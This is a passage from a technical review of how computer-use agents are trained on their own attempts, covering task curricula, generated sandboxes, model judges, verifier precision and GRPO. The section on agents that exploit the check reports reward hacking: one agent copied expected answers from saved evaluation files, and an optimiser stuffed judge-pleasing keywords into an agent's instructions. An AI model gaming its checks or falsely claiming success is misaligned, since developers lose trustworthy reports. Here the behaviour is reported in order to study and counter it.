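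| Success rate | At least one success in eight attempts | Both a success and a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 15% | 15% |
| 10% | 57% | 57% |
| 30% | 94% | 94% |
| 50% | over 99% | 99% |
| 90% | nearly 100% | 57% |
| 98% | nearly 100% | 15% |
| 100% | 100% | 0% |

The balance of successes and failures within a group also affects the total size of its advantages. With four of each, every advantage is 1 or −1, so their absolute values add up to 8, compared with about 5.3 for one success and seven failures.

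Imitation has a similar problem. As with STaR, tasks the agent never solves give it nothing to copy, and tasks it always solves show it only what it already does reliably.

This argument is about the amount of signal per attempt, which isn't quite the same as the signal's value. A rare success may show the agent something it almost never does, and GRPO gives a lone success among eight attempts an advantage of about 2.6, compared with 1 in an evenly split group. But rare successes are hard to find. ZeroGUI makes 64 attempts per task and drops tasks that the agent always or never solves. At a 2% success rate, 64 attempts include at least one success about 73% of the time, but they take eight times as much computation as eight attempts.

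Judging errors also matter more when successes are rare. If a judge wrongly passes 5% of failed attempts and the agent succeeds 2% of the time, false successes would outnumber real ones by more than two to one. At a 50% success rate, there would be 20 real successes for each false one.

### How ACuRL adjusts its tasks

*Autonomous Continual Learning for Environment Adaptation of Computer-Use Agents* (Xue, Liao and colleagues, 2026) introduces ACuRL, which trains an agent on a chosen application without human-written tasks. It is designed to keep tasks near the middle of this range.

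1. The agent explores the application freely, with no goal, while the system records its screens and actions.
2. The agent looks through real documents that the researchers collected from the web, such as slide decks, without changing them. For programs with few suitable documents, such as the mathematics program KAlgebra, it relies on exploration.
3. GPT-5 uses these records to write simple starter tasks. The agent attempts them but doesn't train on them, since their only purpose is to show what it can already do.
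4. The agent attempts each task eight times, and an automated judge called CUAJudge decides which attempts succeeded. A task is easy if the success rate is above 70%, hard if it is below 30%, and medium otherwise.
5. GPT-5 writes 256 new tasks based on these results. The agent trains on them, and the cycle returns to step 4.

GPT-5 replaces easy tasks with more demanding ones that combine several goals or add constraints. For a medium task, it keeps the skills but changes the document, the user or the purpose. For a hard task, it turns one of the underlying skills into a separate goal that a user might plausibly have. In the presentation program LibreOffice Impress, a first-round task was to rename a slide, and a third-round task was to draw a connector from the top of a pyramid to a particular phrase.

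The prompt rules out step-by-step instructions, which would tell the agent what to click. It also forbids vague words such as "some" and "any", so that each task has one definite outcome to check.

With eight attempts, "medium" means three, four or five successes. A task with a true success rate of 50% will still fall outside that range about 29% of the time, and GPT-5 will then treat it as easy or hard. An impossible task also looks like a very hard one, so GPT-5 may try to break it down.

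Invalid tasks seem to be uncommon. Reviewers examined 144 tasks from three rounds and six applications and judged 94% valid, meaning that they made sense and the agent could carry them out. The eight invalid tasks were ambiguous, lacked information or required a function that the application didn't have. Allowing for the size of the sample, the true share of valid tasks is probably between 89% and 97%. But a valid task can still be trivial or repetitive.

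To test whether the adjustment helped, Xue and colleagues trained the same agent on Impress in three ways. The agent started at 31.1%.

| Practice tasks | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New each round, adjusted to the agent's results | 34.2% | 38.8% | 40.7% |
| New each round, not adjusted | 29.8% | 33.6% | 36.4% |
| The first round's tasks throughout | 34.2% | 34.0% | 32.6% |

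Fresh tasks clearly matter, since the agent that practised on a fixed set stopped improving after one round, which Xue and colleagues attribute to overfitting. The evidence for adjusting the difficulty is weaker. The final gap of 4.3 points is about five of the 107 test tasks, or at most about 1.6 standard errors by the rule of thumb applied to UI-TARS above.

In ACuRL, a separate model writes the practice tasks because the agent, UI-TARS, follows general instructions too poorly to write them itself. The task-writing model doesn't have to be a leading one. After one round, a different agent's score on Impress rose from 27.0% to 30.8% with tasks from GPT-5, and to 29.5% with tasks from the small open model Qwen3-VL-8B. GPT-5's task writing cost about $10 per round.

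### SEAgent's guidebook for unfamiliar software

*SEAgent* (2025) deals with software that may also be new to the model that writes the tasks. The system starts from a screenshot of the program and uses three open models. The 7B UI-TARS model attempts the tasks. The World State Model describes what changed on the screen and judges the attempts. Qwen2.5-72B writes the tasks and keeps a guidebook to the software.

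For example, an early task in Impress is to add a rectangle. When the agent succeeds, a panel with colour and transparency settings appears. The World State Model describes the panel, Qwen2.5-72B adds the settings to the guidebook, and the next set of tasks includes drawing a green rectangle with 50% transparency. The team ran three such phases for each application because the gains levelled off after that.

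The World State Model also finds the first mistake in a trace, which annotators did for UI-TARS. If an attempt fails at step 9, the system treats the first eight actions as correct and the ninth as wrong. If an attempt succeeds but includes unnecessary steps, only the actions before the first unnecessary step count as correct. Training then rewards actions similar to the correct ones and pushes the agent away from the wrong ones.

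The team trained this judge on 860 traces from Chrome annotated by GPT-4o, keeping only those where GPT-4o's verdict matched OSWorld's checker. When it judged an OSWorld attempt successful, it was right 73.9% of the time, almost as often as GPT-4o at 74.6%.

If tasks of middling difficulty are best for practice, SEAgent's were too easy. The judge counted 70% of the agent's attempts at the initial tasks as successes, and 66% to 77% in later phases, although the agent had started with a success rate of only 11.3% on OSWorld's tasks for the same applications. This matters less than in ACuRL, because SEAgent doesn't compare whole attempts. It samples several possible actions for one step and compares each with the action the judge approved, so it can learn from a task even when every attempt succeeds.

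The researchers compared the guidebook with the approach of NNetNav, an earlier system that explores first and then writes instructions to fit what the agent did. When Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the tasks, agents trained with the NNetNav approach scored 43.6% on the code editor VS Code, and those trained with the guidebook scored 42.3%. On Celestia, an astronomy program much less familiar to the models, the NNetNav approach led to a score of 5.1% and the guidebook to 12.1%. The NNetNav approach produced successful traces efficiently, but many of its tasks were alike. This may explain its lower score on Celestia, though the gap there amounts to little more than two of the 33 test tasks.

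To build one agent that could use several applications, the team first trained a specialist for each of five. It then trained a fresh copy of UI-TARS to imitate 3,500 of the specialists' successful traces, and finally trained this generalist with RL on all five applications.

| Agent | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Original UI-TARS-7B | 11.3% |
| One agent trained directly on all five applications | 30.6% |
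| Five specialists, each tested on its own application | 32.2% |
| Generalist after imitating the specialists | 27.9% |
| The same generalist after RL | 34.5% |

The improvement from 11.3% is large, but the order of the top three results is less certain. The final generalist beat the specialists by the equivalent of about three test tasks, and it benefited from their training plus another round of its own. *SEAgent* reports that a human expert could finish any task in fewer than 20 steps.

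### Generating the environment and its checker together

ZeroGUI, ACuRL and SEAgent all need an application that already runs in a sandbox, and rely on a model to judge success. Several projects from 2026 generate a starting state and a program that checks the result along with the task, and some generate the application too.

In CUA-Gym, one coding agent prepares two virtual machines for each task, one in the starting state and one with the task already completed. A second agent writes the checker. This agent can see the instruction and both machines but not the first agent's code, because a checker written with that code in view tends to test for the same procedure rather than for a completed task. The agents revise their work until the checker distinguishes the two machines. Models then carry out several reviews to find unclear or exploitable tasks, and a stronger agent attempts each task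 to confirm that it is possible.

Wang and colleagues produced 32,112 tasks this way, covering 16 desktop applications and 94 imitation web applications. Training on about a third of them raised a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model from 54.5% to 62.1% on OSWorld-Verified, and a 397-billion-parameter model from 62.2% to 72.6%. On WebArena, whose sites were not in the training set, the models gained only 3.7 and 2.0 points. The team reports only one run of its largest experiments.

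Wang and colleagues also conclude that a variety of applications provides a benefit that more traces cannot, but their experiment doesn't quite establish this. With 3,000 traces, increasing the number of applications from 10 to 80 brought a modest gain, and doubling the traces across those 80 brought a larger one. They didn't test 6,000 traces from the 10 applications, which would have shown whether volume could make up for a lack of variety.

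OpenComputer builds its checkers before it generates tasks. For each of 33 desktop applications, a coding agent writes and tests programs that inspect the application's files, settings and history. A separate step proposes tasks without access to these programs, so that the tasks don't drift towards whatever is easiest to check. The system then discards trivial tasks, adds new checks where it can, and periodically looks for neglected features and repetitive tasks.

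Some agents did far worse on the resulting 1,000 tasks than on OSWorld-Verified. GUI-OWL-1.5-8B fell from 52.3% to 5.7%, while GPT-5.4 fell only from 75.0% to 68.3%. The uneven drops suggest that some agents' skills are closely tied to the kind of task in OSWorld, although the new tasks may also be harder.

Generated environments need checking as well. In *Gym-Anything*, Aggarwal, Neubig and Welleck (2026) found that coding agents often left a program on its setup screen, filled it with placeholder data or declared the work finished without running it. They added a second agent that inspects screenshots and logs and sends faulty environments back. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) also repaired generated websites before training, and found that the gains levelled off after three or four rounds. Its agent was a very small model that read the page's structure rather than screenshots.

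### What sandboxes leave out

Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *GUI-GENESIS*, tested whether practice in imitation apps carries over to real ones. They built a small web application for each of 969 tasks from the mini-apps inside WeChat, the Chinese messaging service, and trained one agent in these copies and another in the live apps. Both agents then attempted 149 new tasks in the live apps. The agent trained in the copies completed 42.28% of them and the agent trained in the live apps 40.94%, compared with 36.91% before this training.

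The two trained agents' scores differed by two tasks, so the copies were about as useful as the real apps, not clearly better. The rewards also came from different sources, code in the copies and a model's judgement in the real apps. Still, the copies responded about ten times faster and saved more than $28,000 per pass through the training tasks.

These results cover only what a copy can reproduce, and much software is hard to put in a sandbox. Aggarwal and colleagues listed about 16,600 programs that people use at work and found only about 3,400 that could run in one. The rest required an online account, a paid licence or special hardware, or had no graphical interface. The team substituted similar programs where it could, but an agent that practises on a substitute doesn't learn the layout and quirks of the original.

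CUA-Gym's imitation websites omit login procedures, connections to outside services, network delays, rate limits and rare server failures. An agent trained on them gets no practice with an expired session or a page that stays blank for ten seconds. During RL, the CUA-Gym agent learned to issue several actions at once, which shortened its traces by 33% to 45%. It generally did this only when the outcome was predictable, as in opening a menu and choosing an item. But the menu may open more slowly on a real site than in the imitation, and the second click could then land on something else.

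Copies also tend to leave out other people. Each CUA-Gym session is isolated, so no colleague edits the document or replies to an email while the agent works. OSWorld 2.0 is a partial exception because it includes mid-task messages and a simulated user. Live services also vary in ways a fixed copy doesn't. Hu and colleagues point to A/B tests, in which a company shows different versions of a page to different users.

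Payments are easy to imitate up to the final click, but a practice purchase spends no real money, even if the agent buys the wrong item twice. The agent learns to be careful only if the checker penalises such mistakes. CUA-Gym's checkers examine only the final state, so they can't distinguish a clean edit from one that deleted the user's work and then recreated it.

Resetting the machine after every attempt also keeps the agent from encountering the long-term consequences of its actions. A developer can start a task with a crowded inbox, but the agent didn't create that inbox and won't have to use it tomorrow. In real use, a misfiled document or a changed setting may cause no trouble until weeks later, in a different task.

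## Deciding which traces to keep

After a round of practice, the developer has to find out which traces show a completed task. A check can reject a real success, which wastes a good trace, or accept a failure (a false positive), which teaches the agent to repeat it. Developers usually start with the checks that take the least compute or labor, so that fewer traces need the others. The UI-TARS team, for example, used rules first, then a scoring model, then annotators.

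| Check | Cost | What it catches | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple rules about the trace | Almost nothing | Crashes, loops, attempts the agent abandoned | Tidy attempts with the wrong result |
| A verifier that inspects the final state | Hours to write, little to run | Unsaved files, wrong values, missing records | Valid results its author didn't foresee, damage it doesn't look for |
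| A model judge | A fraction of a cent to about ten cents per trace | Visible failures, including on open-ended tasks | Hidden changes, false claims of success |
| People | Up to an hour of work per trace | Ambiguous cases and unusual solutions | Small errors deep in a long trace |

### Rules and verifiers

Simple rules check only the form of a trace, so they cannot detect a wrong figure in a neatly finished spreadsheet. They can, however, remove failures that were not the agent's fault. In *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark for judges, first discarding attempts in which the network failed, the machine froze or a website blocked the agent.

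A verifier can check whether a task succeeded by opening the saved file or querying the application's database, so an agent can't pass merely by claiming success. For browser games, ByteDance's *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025) describes short scripts that read the score, level and remaining lives directly from the running game.

*SeekJudge* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes other weaknesses of verifiers. A task may have more valid answers than its author can list. A new version of the application may break the code that reads its state. The expected answer may also go out of date, for instance when a task asks who a company's chief executive is and the company appoints a new one.

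Because of these weaknesses, verifiers reject many good web traces. In *AgentRewardBench*, Lù and Kazemnejad (2025) had experts review 1,302 traces from web agents and found that the usual verifiers under-report success. According to figures that Wan and colleagues quote, 83.8% of the traces the verifiers accepted were real successes, but they accepted only 55.9% of all real successes. The main harm from such a filter is lost data, though it may also narrow the training set to the form of answer the author expected.

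Models can write verifiers too, but a script is unreliable if the model hasn't examined the application first. *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that writes one script per task. On OSWorld, its scripts accepted 25.9% of failed attempts, only slightly better than the 27.9% accepted by a model that judged the trace. On scientific software, some scripts looked for the data in the wrong place. CUA-Gym guards against this by testing scripts on one machine where the task is finished and one where it isn't.

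### How many of the kept traces are real successes

Suppose the agent succeeds in a share $s$ of its attempts. The judge accepts a share $h$ of the real successes (its hit rate, or recall) and a share $f$ of the failures (its false-positive rate). Out of $N$ traces, it keeps $Nsh$ successes and $N(1-s)f$ failures. The share of kept traces that are real successes, called the judge's precision, is therefore

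$$\text{precision} = \frac{sh}{sh + (1-s)f}$$

The table applies this to 1,000 traces and a judge with a hit rate of 85% and a false-positive rate of 10%.

| Agent's success rate | Real successes kept | Failures kept | Share of kept traces that are real successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 425 of 500 | 50 of 500 | 89% |
| 20% | 170 of 200 | 80 of 800 | 68% |
| 5% | 42.5 of 50 | 95 of 950 | 31% |

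The judge is equally good in all three rows. Its precision falls because harder tasks produce more failures for it to accept by mistake. The same formula written as odds makes this clearer:

$$\frac{\text{real successes kept}}{\text{failures kept}} = \frac{s}{1-s} \times \frac{h}{f}$$

Filtering with this judge multiplies the odds that a trace is a success by 8.5, whatever the success rate. At a success rate of 20%, the odds rise from 1 to 4 to 8.5 to 4. At 5%, they rise from 1 to 19 to 8.5 to 19, so the kept traces still include more than twice as many failures as successes.

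For hard tasks, lowering the judge's false-positive rate helps much more than raising its hit rate. If the agent succeeds 5% of the time, recognising every success would raise the share of real successes among the kept traces only from 31% to 34%, while halving the false-positive rate would raise it to 47%. Reaching 90% would take a false-positive rate of about 0.5%. A strict judge that discards a third of the successes can therefore be worth using if the developer can collect more traces.

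The calculation assumes that the judge's error rates stay the same as tasks get harder, which is probably optimistic. In the OSReward data, failed attempts were much longer than successful ones, and longer traces are harder to judge. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 11.1% of the failures in the full set but 30.3% in a subset made up mostly of traces that human annotators had disagreed on. That subset was hard to judge, but its tasks were not necessarily harder for the agent.

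### CUAJudge and the trouble with agreement

In ACuRL, the rewards come from CUAJudge, which Xue and colleagues developed from WebJudge, an earlier judge for web tasks. For example, CUAJudge might assess an agent's attempt to rename the fifth slide "Future Trends".

1. A model turns the instruction into key points. Here, the agent must have changed the fifth slide, and the new name must match exactly.
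2. A model rates the screenshots for relevance and keeps the useful ones.
3. CUAJudge compares the first and last states and lists what changed.
4. It decides whether the agent met each key point, citing the screenshots and actions that support the decision, and then gives one verdict on the whole attempt.

Comparing states mainly helps the judge recognise successes. Without the comparison, recall on traces from Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 86.4% to 76.1%. The comparison doesn't reliably reduce false positives, since precision was slightly higher without it for three of the four agents tested. Judging 107 traces with CUAJudge costs about $0.40 when a small open model selects the screenshots.

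On 288 traces from ACuRL's training, CUAJudge agreed with human reviewers 93.7% of the time. That figure combines two kinds of error, accepting failed traces and rejecting successful ones, and it depends on how many of the traces were successes. Xue and colleagues' larger comparison, with OSWorld's verifiers, shows how misleading an agreement rate can be. The last two columns below can be calculated from the other three.

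| Agent that produced the traces | Agreement | Precision | Recall | Implied success rate | Implied false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 85.9% | 82.1% | 84.8% | 42% | 13% |
| OpenAI o3 | 89.4% | 42.1% | 50.0% | 9% | 7% |

CUAJudge agreed with the verifiers more often on o3's traces and accepted a smaller share of the failures, but most of the o3 traces it accepted were failures. Rejecting every o3 trace would have agreed with the verifiers about 91% of the time.

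The same calculation for the 288 training traces gives a success rate of about 54% and a false-positive rate of about 6%. CUAJudge's precision on these traces was 94.5%, partly because ACuRL is designed to use tasks of medium difficulty. If the agent had succeeded on only 5% of tasks, the same error rates would have given a precision of roughly 44%.

### When the agent judges itself

Many tasks on ordinary websites have neither a verifier nor a reference answer. For these, the UI-TARS-2 team used UI-TARS-2 itself as the judge. It reads the full text history of an attempt and the last five screenshots, the most that fit in its input, and produces a score. The team trained the model for judging with annotated examples and a separate round of RL.

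This judge had an F1 score of 83.8 on 300 human-annotated traces. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it doesn't show either one separately. A precision of 75% and a recall of 95%, for example, would also give 83.8. The *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* acknowledges "a relatively high false positive rate".

It argues that such a judge can still be useful because a failed attempt contains many correct steps that deserve reward. But the reward also reinforces the mistake and the false claim of success at the end. The model's OSWorld score rose from 43.0% to 47.5% during RL, so the judge was evidently good enough for some progress, although other parts of that training used reference answers and game scripts.

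A model that judges its own work may repeat its own mistakes. If the agent misreads a greyed-out Save button as a sign that the file is saved, it will probably misread the button again when it judges the trace. The judge also has limited input, so if the agent deleted the wrong file 20 steps before the end, the judge can find out only from the agent's own text.

Sun, Cheng and colleagues tested 27 models as judges with almost the same input, the text history and the last five screenshots. Removing the agent's reasoning and actions lowered accuracy by 7.2 points on average and changed 22.7% of the verdicts. Changing which screenshots the judges saw moved accuracy by less than half a point. The judges relied mostly on the agent's account of what it had done, so they often accepted confident false reports. In two thirds of their errors, they accepted an incomplete task as complete.

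Using a different model as the judge only partly helps, because the models tended to fail on the same traces. A majority vote among the best three was about one point more accurate than the best single judge. For 99% of traces, at least one judge gave the right verdict, but a vote can't identify which one. Having several judges was more useful when the team built training data for its own cheaper judge. It kept only the traces on which almost all the strong judges agreed, about 85% of the total. Discarding doubtful cases works for filtering training data but not for a benchmark, which has to score every attempt.

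### How accurate judges are

*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) notes that no model judge exceeded 70% precision in the original AgentRewardBench results. Newer judges do better in results that Wan and colleagues compiled on the same benchmark. These judges include their own SeekJudge-9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters.

| Check | Precision | Recall |
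|---|---|---|
| The benchmarks' own verifiers | 83.8% | 55.9% |
| WebJudge, using o4-mini | 82.0% | 47.8% |
| CUAJudge, using GPT-5-mini | 75.2% | 53.6% |
| SEAgent's World State Model | 71.2% | 72.2% |
| SeekJudge-9B | 74.2% | 79.2% |

SeekJudge-9B recognises far more successes than the verifiers do, but with lower precision. Wan and colleagues also used it to provide rewards for RL on OSWorld tasks. Averaged over two agents and three groups of tasks, the resulting agents scored 3.3 points (about 2.9 standard errors) higher on test tasks than agents trained with OSWorld's verifiers. The verifiers also scored the test tasks, so the scoring did not favour the model judge.

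Rosset and colleagues' own judge, the Universal Verifier, puts more weight on avoiding false positives. Despite its name, it is a model judge, not a program that inspects the computer. It writes its criteria before reading the trace, so that the agent's actions can't influence them, and then selects the most relevant screenshots for each criterion. A separate pass looks for side effects, such as a warranty the user never asked for.

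| Judge | False positives, 140 internal traces | False positives, 106 external traces |
|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager's judge, using GPT-4o | 45% | 60% |
| WebJudge, using o4-mini | 22% | 40% |
| Universal Verifier, using GPT-5.2 | 1% | 8% |

The Universal Verifier rejects about a third of real successes in both the internal and external traces. An expert refined it on the internal traces over 32 experiments, so the external traces, where it accepts 8% of failures, are the better guide to its accuracy on new data. The difference between the internal and external error rates matters for hard tasks. If an agent succeeds 5% of the time, 78% of the kept traces would be real successes at the internal error rates, but only 31% at the external rates.

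Better models alone don't solve the problem. When Rosset and colleagues ran WebVoyager's judge on GPT-5.2 as well, its false-positive rate on the internal set fell from 45% to 10%, but the share of real successes it rejected rose from 24% to 44%.

VeriCUA checks the agent's report of success by inspecting the machine after the attempt. It can open files, query databases and take new screenshots, and it can decline to give a verdict. On OSWorld, it decided 78% of cases and accepted 13.9% of failures as successes, half the rate of an ordinary judge using the same model. For an old recording, the machine is no longer available, so VeriCUA has to rely on the recorded screens and actions.

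### What human reviewers add

Sun, Cheng and colleagues needed about 800 hours of human work to produce 1,019 reliable labels, or 47 minutes each. Three annotators judged every trace, and two senior reviewers settled their disagreements. For comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 judged the full set for about $100. In real use, users' reactions might supply some human judgement without this extra work.

Human labels also contain errors. Rosset and colleagues asked annotators for a verdict, showed them the Universal Verifier's reasoning, and asked again. The annotators changed 16.6% of their verdicts on whether the task was done, nearly always from success to failure. Some may have deferred to the verifier, but it is also likely that some had missed failures the first time. Rosset and colleagues also re-examined 30 traces that AgentRewardBench's experts had marked as successful, and disagreed with eight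 of the labels.

Some of these disagreements are about what counts as success. If a user asks for a table through one booking site and the agent books it through another, one reviewer may accept the result and another may not. More careful reading won't settle such a case, so the developer has to write down a standard. OSReward's annotators, for example, had to fail any answer the agent hadn't obtained or checked on the computer, even if it was right.

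Having people review every trace is too expensive, so they are most useful for measuring how well a judge works. If they read a random sample of the traces the judge accepted in the current round, they can estimate its precision directly, without assuming anything about the success rate.

### Whole traces or single steps

Judging a trace as a whole doesn't show which steps are worth copying, so Rosset and colleagues score the agent's conduct separately from the outcome. An agent that finds the right product but is stopped by a login page has failed the task, though its steps up to that point may be good examples. An agent can also complete a task through a lucky guess, which is not a good example to copy.

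*Video-Based Reward Modeling for Computer-Use Agents* (2026) describes the technical trade-offs in judging traces. Checking only the final state takes little compute but is coarse. Giving a model every screenshot covers more, but the images take so much memory that developers often shrink them, which can hide a small but decisive detail. Judging step by step usually takes a model call for every step, and errors can accumulate across steps.

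More screenshots can also distract a judge. Wan and colleagues always included the decisive screenshot and added others from the same trace. The judge's accuracy fell as they added more, but noise images of the same total size did not lower it. They estimate that CUAJudge would fill a 128,000-token input at about 90 images, and Alibaba's *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026) already describes RL on traces of more than 100 steps. SeekJudge avoids the problem by summarising each step in text and then opening one screenshot at a time to answer a specific question.

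Judges are still poor at finding individual mistakes. Wan and colleagues had people label 5,634 steps, about 500 of which were wrong. The best judge they tested on these labels, a version of SeekJudge with larger models, found 43.0% of the wrong steps, and 48.7% of the steps it flagged were wrong. The filtering arithmetic applies here too. Because most steps are correct, even a low false-alarm rate means that many correct steps get flagged.

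Rough step scores may still help when a training method averages them. Adding the mean step score to SeekJudge's overall score raised an agent's test result on Impress from 33.6% to 38.8%. Test results varied by about two points between repeated runs, so the gain is suggestive but not certain. Cutting a trace at its first supposed error depends much more on each judgement being correct.

### Agents that exploit the check

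A judge's false-positive rate can also rise during training. RL reinforces whatever earns a reward, so an agent may learn to fail in ways the judge marks as success. Researchers call this reward hacking.

A developer can check whether the agent is exploiting the reward by scoring training attempts with a second check that doesn't affect the reward. Xue and colleagues had human reviewers judge about 96 traces in each of three successive rounds. The reviewers put CUAJudge's precision at 98.0%, 89.1% and 95.8%, which the researchers took as a sign that the agent had found no shortcut to exploit.

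An agent trained with a judge can do about as well as one trained with verifiers, even though the judge makes errors. In experiments by Wan and colleagues, UI-TARS-1.5-7B averaged 24.5% on test tasks after training with CUAJudge and 22.9% after training with the verifiers, a difference within the noise. But Qwen3-VL-8B scored clearly lower with CUAJudge (25.1%) than with the verifiers (30.2%).

The UI-TARS-2 team inspected rewards by hand and found no substantial reward hacking. A second, independent score would be stronger evidence, because an inspector and the judge can mistake the same failures for successes.

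*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) documents two blatant cases of cheating by self-improving language-model agents, though not necessarily computer-use agents. In one, an agent listed the files in its working directory, found saved results from earlier evaluations and copied out the expected answers. The cheating came to light because the agent passed a faulty test case that no honest attempt could pass. A computer-use agent with shell access could do the same if its developer left the answers on the machine.

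In the other case, an automatic optimiser rewrote an agent's instructions to raise the judge's score. Certain keywords earned higher scores, so the optimiser made the agent begin every explanation with a standard passage full of them. The score went up, but the agent was no more precise at finding defects.

One countermeasure is to keep retraining the judge on the current agent's traces, so that its training data includes new ways of fooling it. Hu and colleagues cite WebRL, a system for web agents, as an example. Another is to make the agent provide evidence that it succeeded. In SmartSnap, which they also describe, the agent learns to collect screenshots that show the task is done, and the judge examines those instead of the whole trace. Hu and colleagues still consider it an open problem to keep a judge reliable while an agent trains against it for a long time.

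## Updating the model from the traces

After judging the traces, the developer can train the model with imitation, corrected steps or RL. These methods differ in what the model learns from failures and how much new interaction it needs. Many recent systems use them in sequence, starting with imitation.

| Method | What it uses from a failed attempt | Main cost | When it stops helping |
|---|---|---|---|
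| Imitating successful traces | Nothing | Collecting and filtering the traces | New successes only repeat what the model already does |
| Training on corrected steps | The wrong step, paired with a better one | Finding the error and supplying the correction | Errors become hard to locate |
| RL on whole attempts | The final result, which makes the actions less likely | Many fresh attempts at every task | All attempts at a task end the same way |

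### Imitation and RL compared

*PRO-CUA* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of training an agent on its own web traces. Each started from the same Qwen3-VL-4B model and ran for ten rounds of 256 tasks.

- Imitation kept the successful traces and trained the model to reproduce their thoughts and actions.
- RL with reference actions went back to the screens in successful traces and had the agent propose several new actions for each. A proposal earned a reward if it matched the action in the trace.
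- PRO-CUA had a model judge each proposal instead. This needs no reference action, so the agent could also practise on screens from failed traces.

The agent did not carry out its proposed actions. The judge had to predict whether each one would help, using only the current screenshot with the proposed click marked on it.

| Training | WebVoyager | Mind2Web-Live | Online-Mind2Web |
|---|---|---|---|
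| None | 27.5% | 18.1% | 16.7% |
| Imitation | 29.7% | 26.4% | 23.7% |
| RL with reference actions | 34.7% | 27.8% | 29.9% |
| PRO-CUA | 42.4% | 34.7% | 28.8% |

The judged version scored about 37% on WebVoyager when limited to screens from successful traces. The judge therefore seems to have added about two points over reference actions, and the failed traces seem to have added most of the remaining gain. PRO-CUA had no such advantage on Online-Mind2Web. The practice tasks were most similar to WebVoyager's, so part of its lead on WebVoyager may not carry over to other sites.

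Imitation has other drawbacks besides ignoring failures. It trains the model to reproduce the reasoning in a trace word for word, even though many other thoughts would lead to the same click. RL instead rewards any reasoning that ends in a good action. Imitation also favours easy tasks. If an agent attempts equal numbers of easy and hard tasks and solves 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones, nine out of ten successful traces come from easy tasks.

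### EvoCUA's synthetic experience

*EvoCUA* (Xue, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent from the Chinese delivery company Meituan and several universities whose training combines imitation with corrected steps. A model wrote the agent's practice tasks and the programs to check them. The agent attempted the tasks in sandboxes, and its training had three stages.

1. A "cold start" on about 1,000 good traces taught the agent the available actions and some habits, such as checking the result before finishing.
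2. Rejection sampling collected tens of thousands of successful traces, with more attempts at tasks the agent found difficult. A judge removed redundant steps before training.
3. DPO used the failures. The system compared a failed attempt with a successful one at the same or an equivalent task, and looked for the first step at which the actions differed although the computer was in effectively the same state.

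As in UI-TARS, one kind of preference pair replaces the wrong action and the other teaches the agent to recover from it, but models rather than annotators construct them. The method can mislabel a step because two different actions may both be sensible ways to reach the goal.

The team measured how much each addition raised the OSWorld-Verified score of two models.

| Addition | Qwen3-VL-32B | OpenCUA-72B |
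|---|---|---|
| A fuller set of actions | +4.84 | not tested |
| Cold start | +2.62 | +2.14 |
| Rejection sampling | +3.13 | +3.69 |
| DPO on failures | +3.21 | +3.02 |
| Another round of rejection sampling and DPO | +1.90 | +1.82 |

These gains account for the 32-billion-parameter model's full rise from 41.0% to 56.7%. The largest came from giving the agent operations it had lacked, such as holding down Shift while clicking. Practice on its own attempts added 8.2 points, shown in the last three rows. A three-point gain is only slightly more than one standard error on a benchmark of this size, so the exact size of each gain is uncertain, but the similar results on both models make a real effect more likely.

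Xue, Peng and colleagues conclude that successful traces contain little noise but also little new information, while failed ones contain a lot of both. Even successful traces need cleaning, because repeated rounds of imitation without it produced agents that clicked endlessly on the same spot. If too many traces end in a declaration of success, the agent stops early, and if too few do, it is unable to stop.

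After training, the 32B model did worse outside computer use. Its score on MMMU, a test of college-level questions with images, fell from 78.1% to 68.1%. The team attributes the drop to the general data it mixed in, which lacked the long reasoning that this model normally writes. The team had chosen that data for the OpenCUA model, which lost only about 1.5 points.

### How GRPO learns from a group of attempts

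RL does without corrections and learns from the results of many attempts. Suppose an agent training with GRPO tries a task eight times and succeeds twice. The two successes have a reward of 1 and the six failures a reward of 0, so the formula given earlier works out as follows:

$$\text{mean} = \frac{2}{8} = 0.25, \qquad \text{std} = \sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.75^2 + 6 \times 0.25^2}{8}} \approx 0.433$$

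$$A_{\text{success}} = \frac{1 - 0.25}{0.433} \approx +1.73, \qquad A_{\text{failure}} = \frac{0 - 0.25}{0.433} \approx -0.58$$

Each success has three times the weight of a failure, and the eight advantages add up to zero.

With eight failures or eight successes, every advantage is zero and the group teaches nothing. Imitation could still have trained on the eight successes.

GRPO also limits how far one batch of results can move the model. Let $\rho$ be the probability of a piece of text under the current model divided by its probability under the model that produced the attempt. The quantity that training maximises is

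$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\ 1-\varepsilon,\ 1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)$$

where "clip" keeps $\rho$ within the stated range. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a successful action that had a probability of 0.30 earns nothing more once its probability passes 0.36. A lucky click can therefore gain only a little from each update.

Lv, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SCALECUA*, tried to avoid wasted groups by choosing tasks according to the agent's recent success rate $\hat p$. The relative chance of choosing a task is

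$$w = \exp\left(-\frac{(\hat p - 0.5)^2}{2 \times 0.25^2}\right)$$

A task's sampling weight is 1 if the agent solves it half the time, about 0.61 at a success rate of 25% or 75%, and about 0.28 at 10% or 90%. The system draws a fifth of each batch without these weights so that it keeps trying other tasks. The complete method raised the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model from 41.8% to 68.7% on OSWorld; without weighted sampling, it reached 63.7%. The generated tasks covered the same ten application areas as OSWorld, so part of the gain comes from practice with the software used in the test. The team also tested the agent on ScienceBoard, which uses scientific programs, but generated practice tasks for those programs too.

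### Credit over a hundred steps

As in the bookmark example, a reward based only on the final result doesn't separate useful steps from mistakes. Suppose an agent works for 100 steps and fails because it overwrote a file at step 40. GRPO gives all 100 steps an advantage of −0.58, including the 39 correct ones before the mistake. *DRACO* (2026) attributes this to GRPO's formula, which applies a single advantage to every token the agent wrote.

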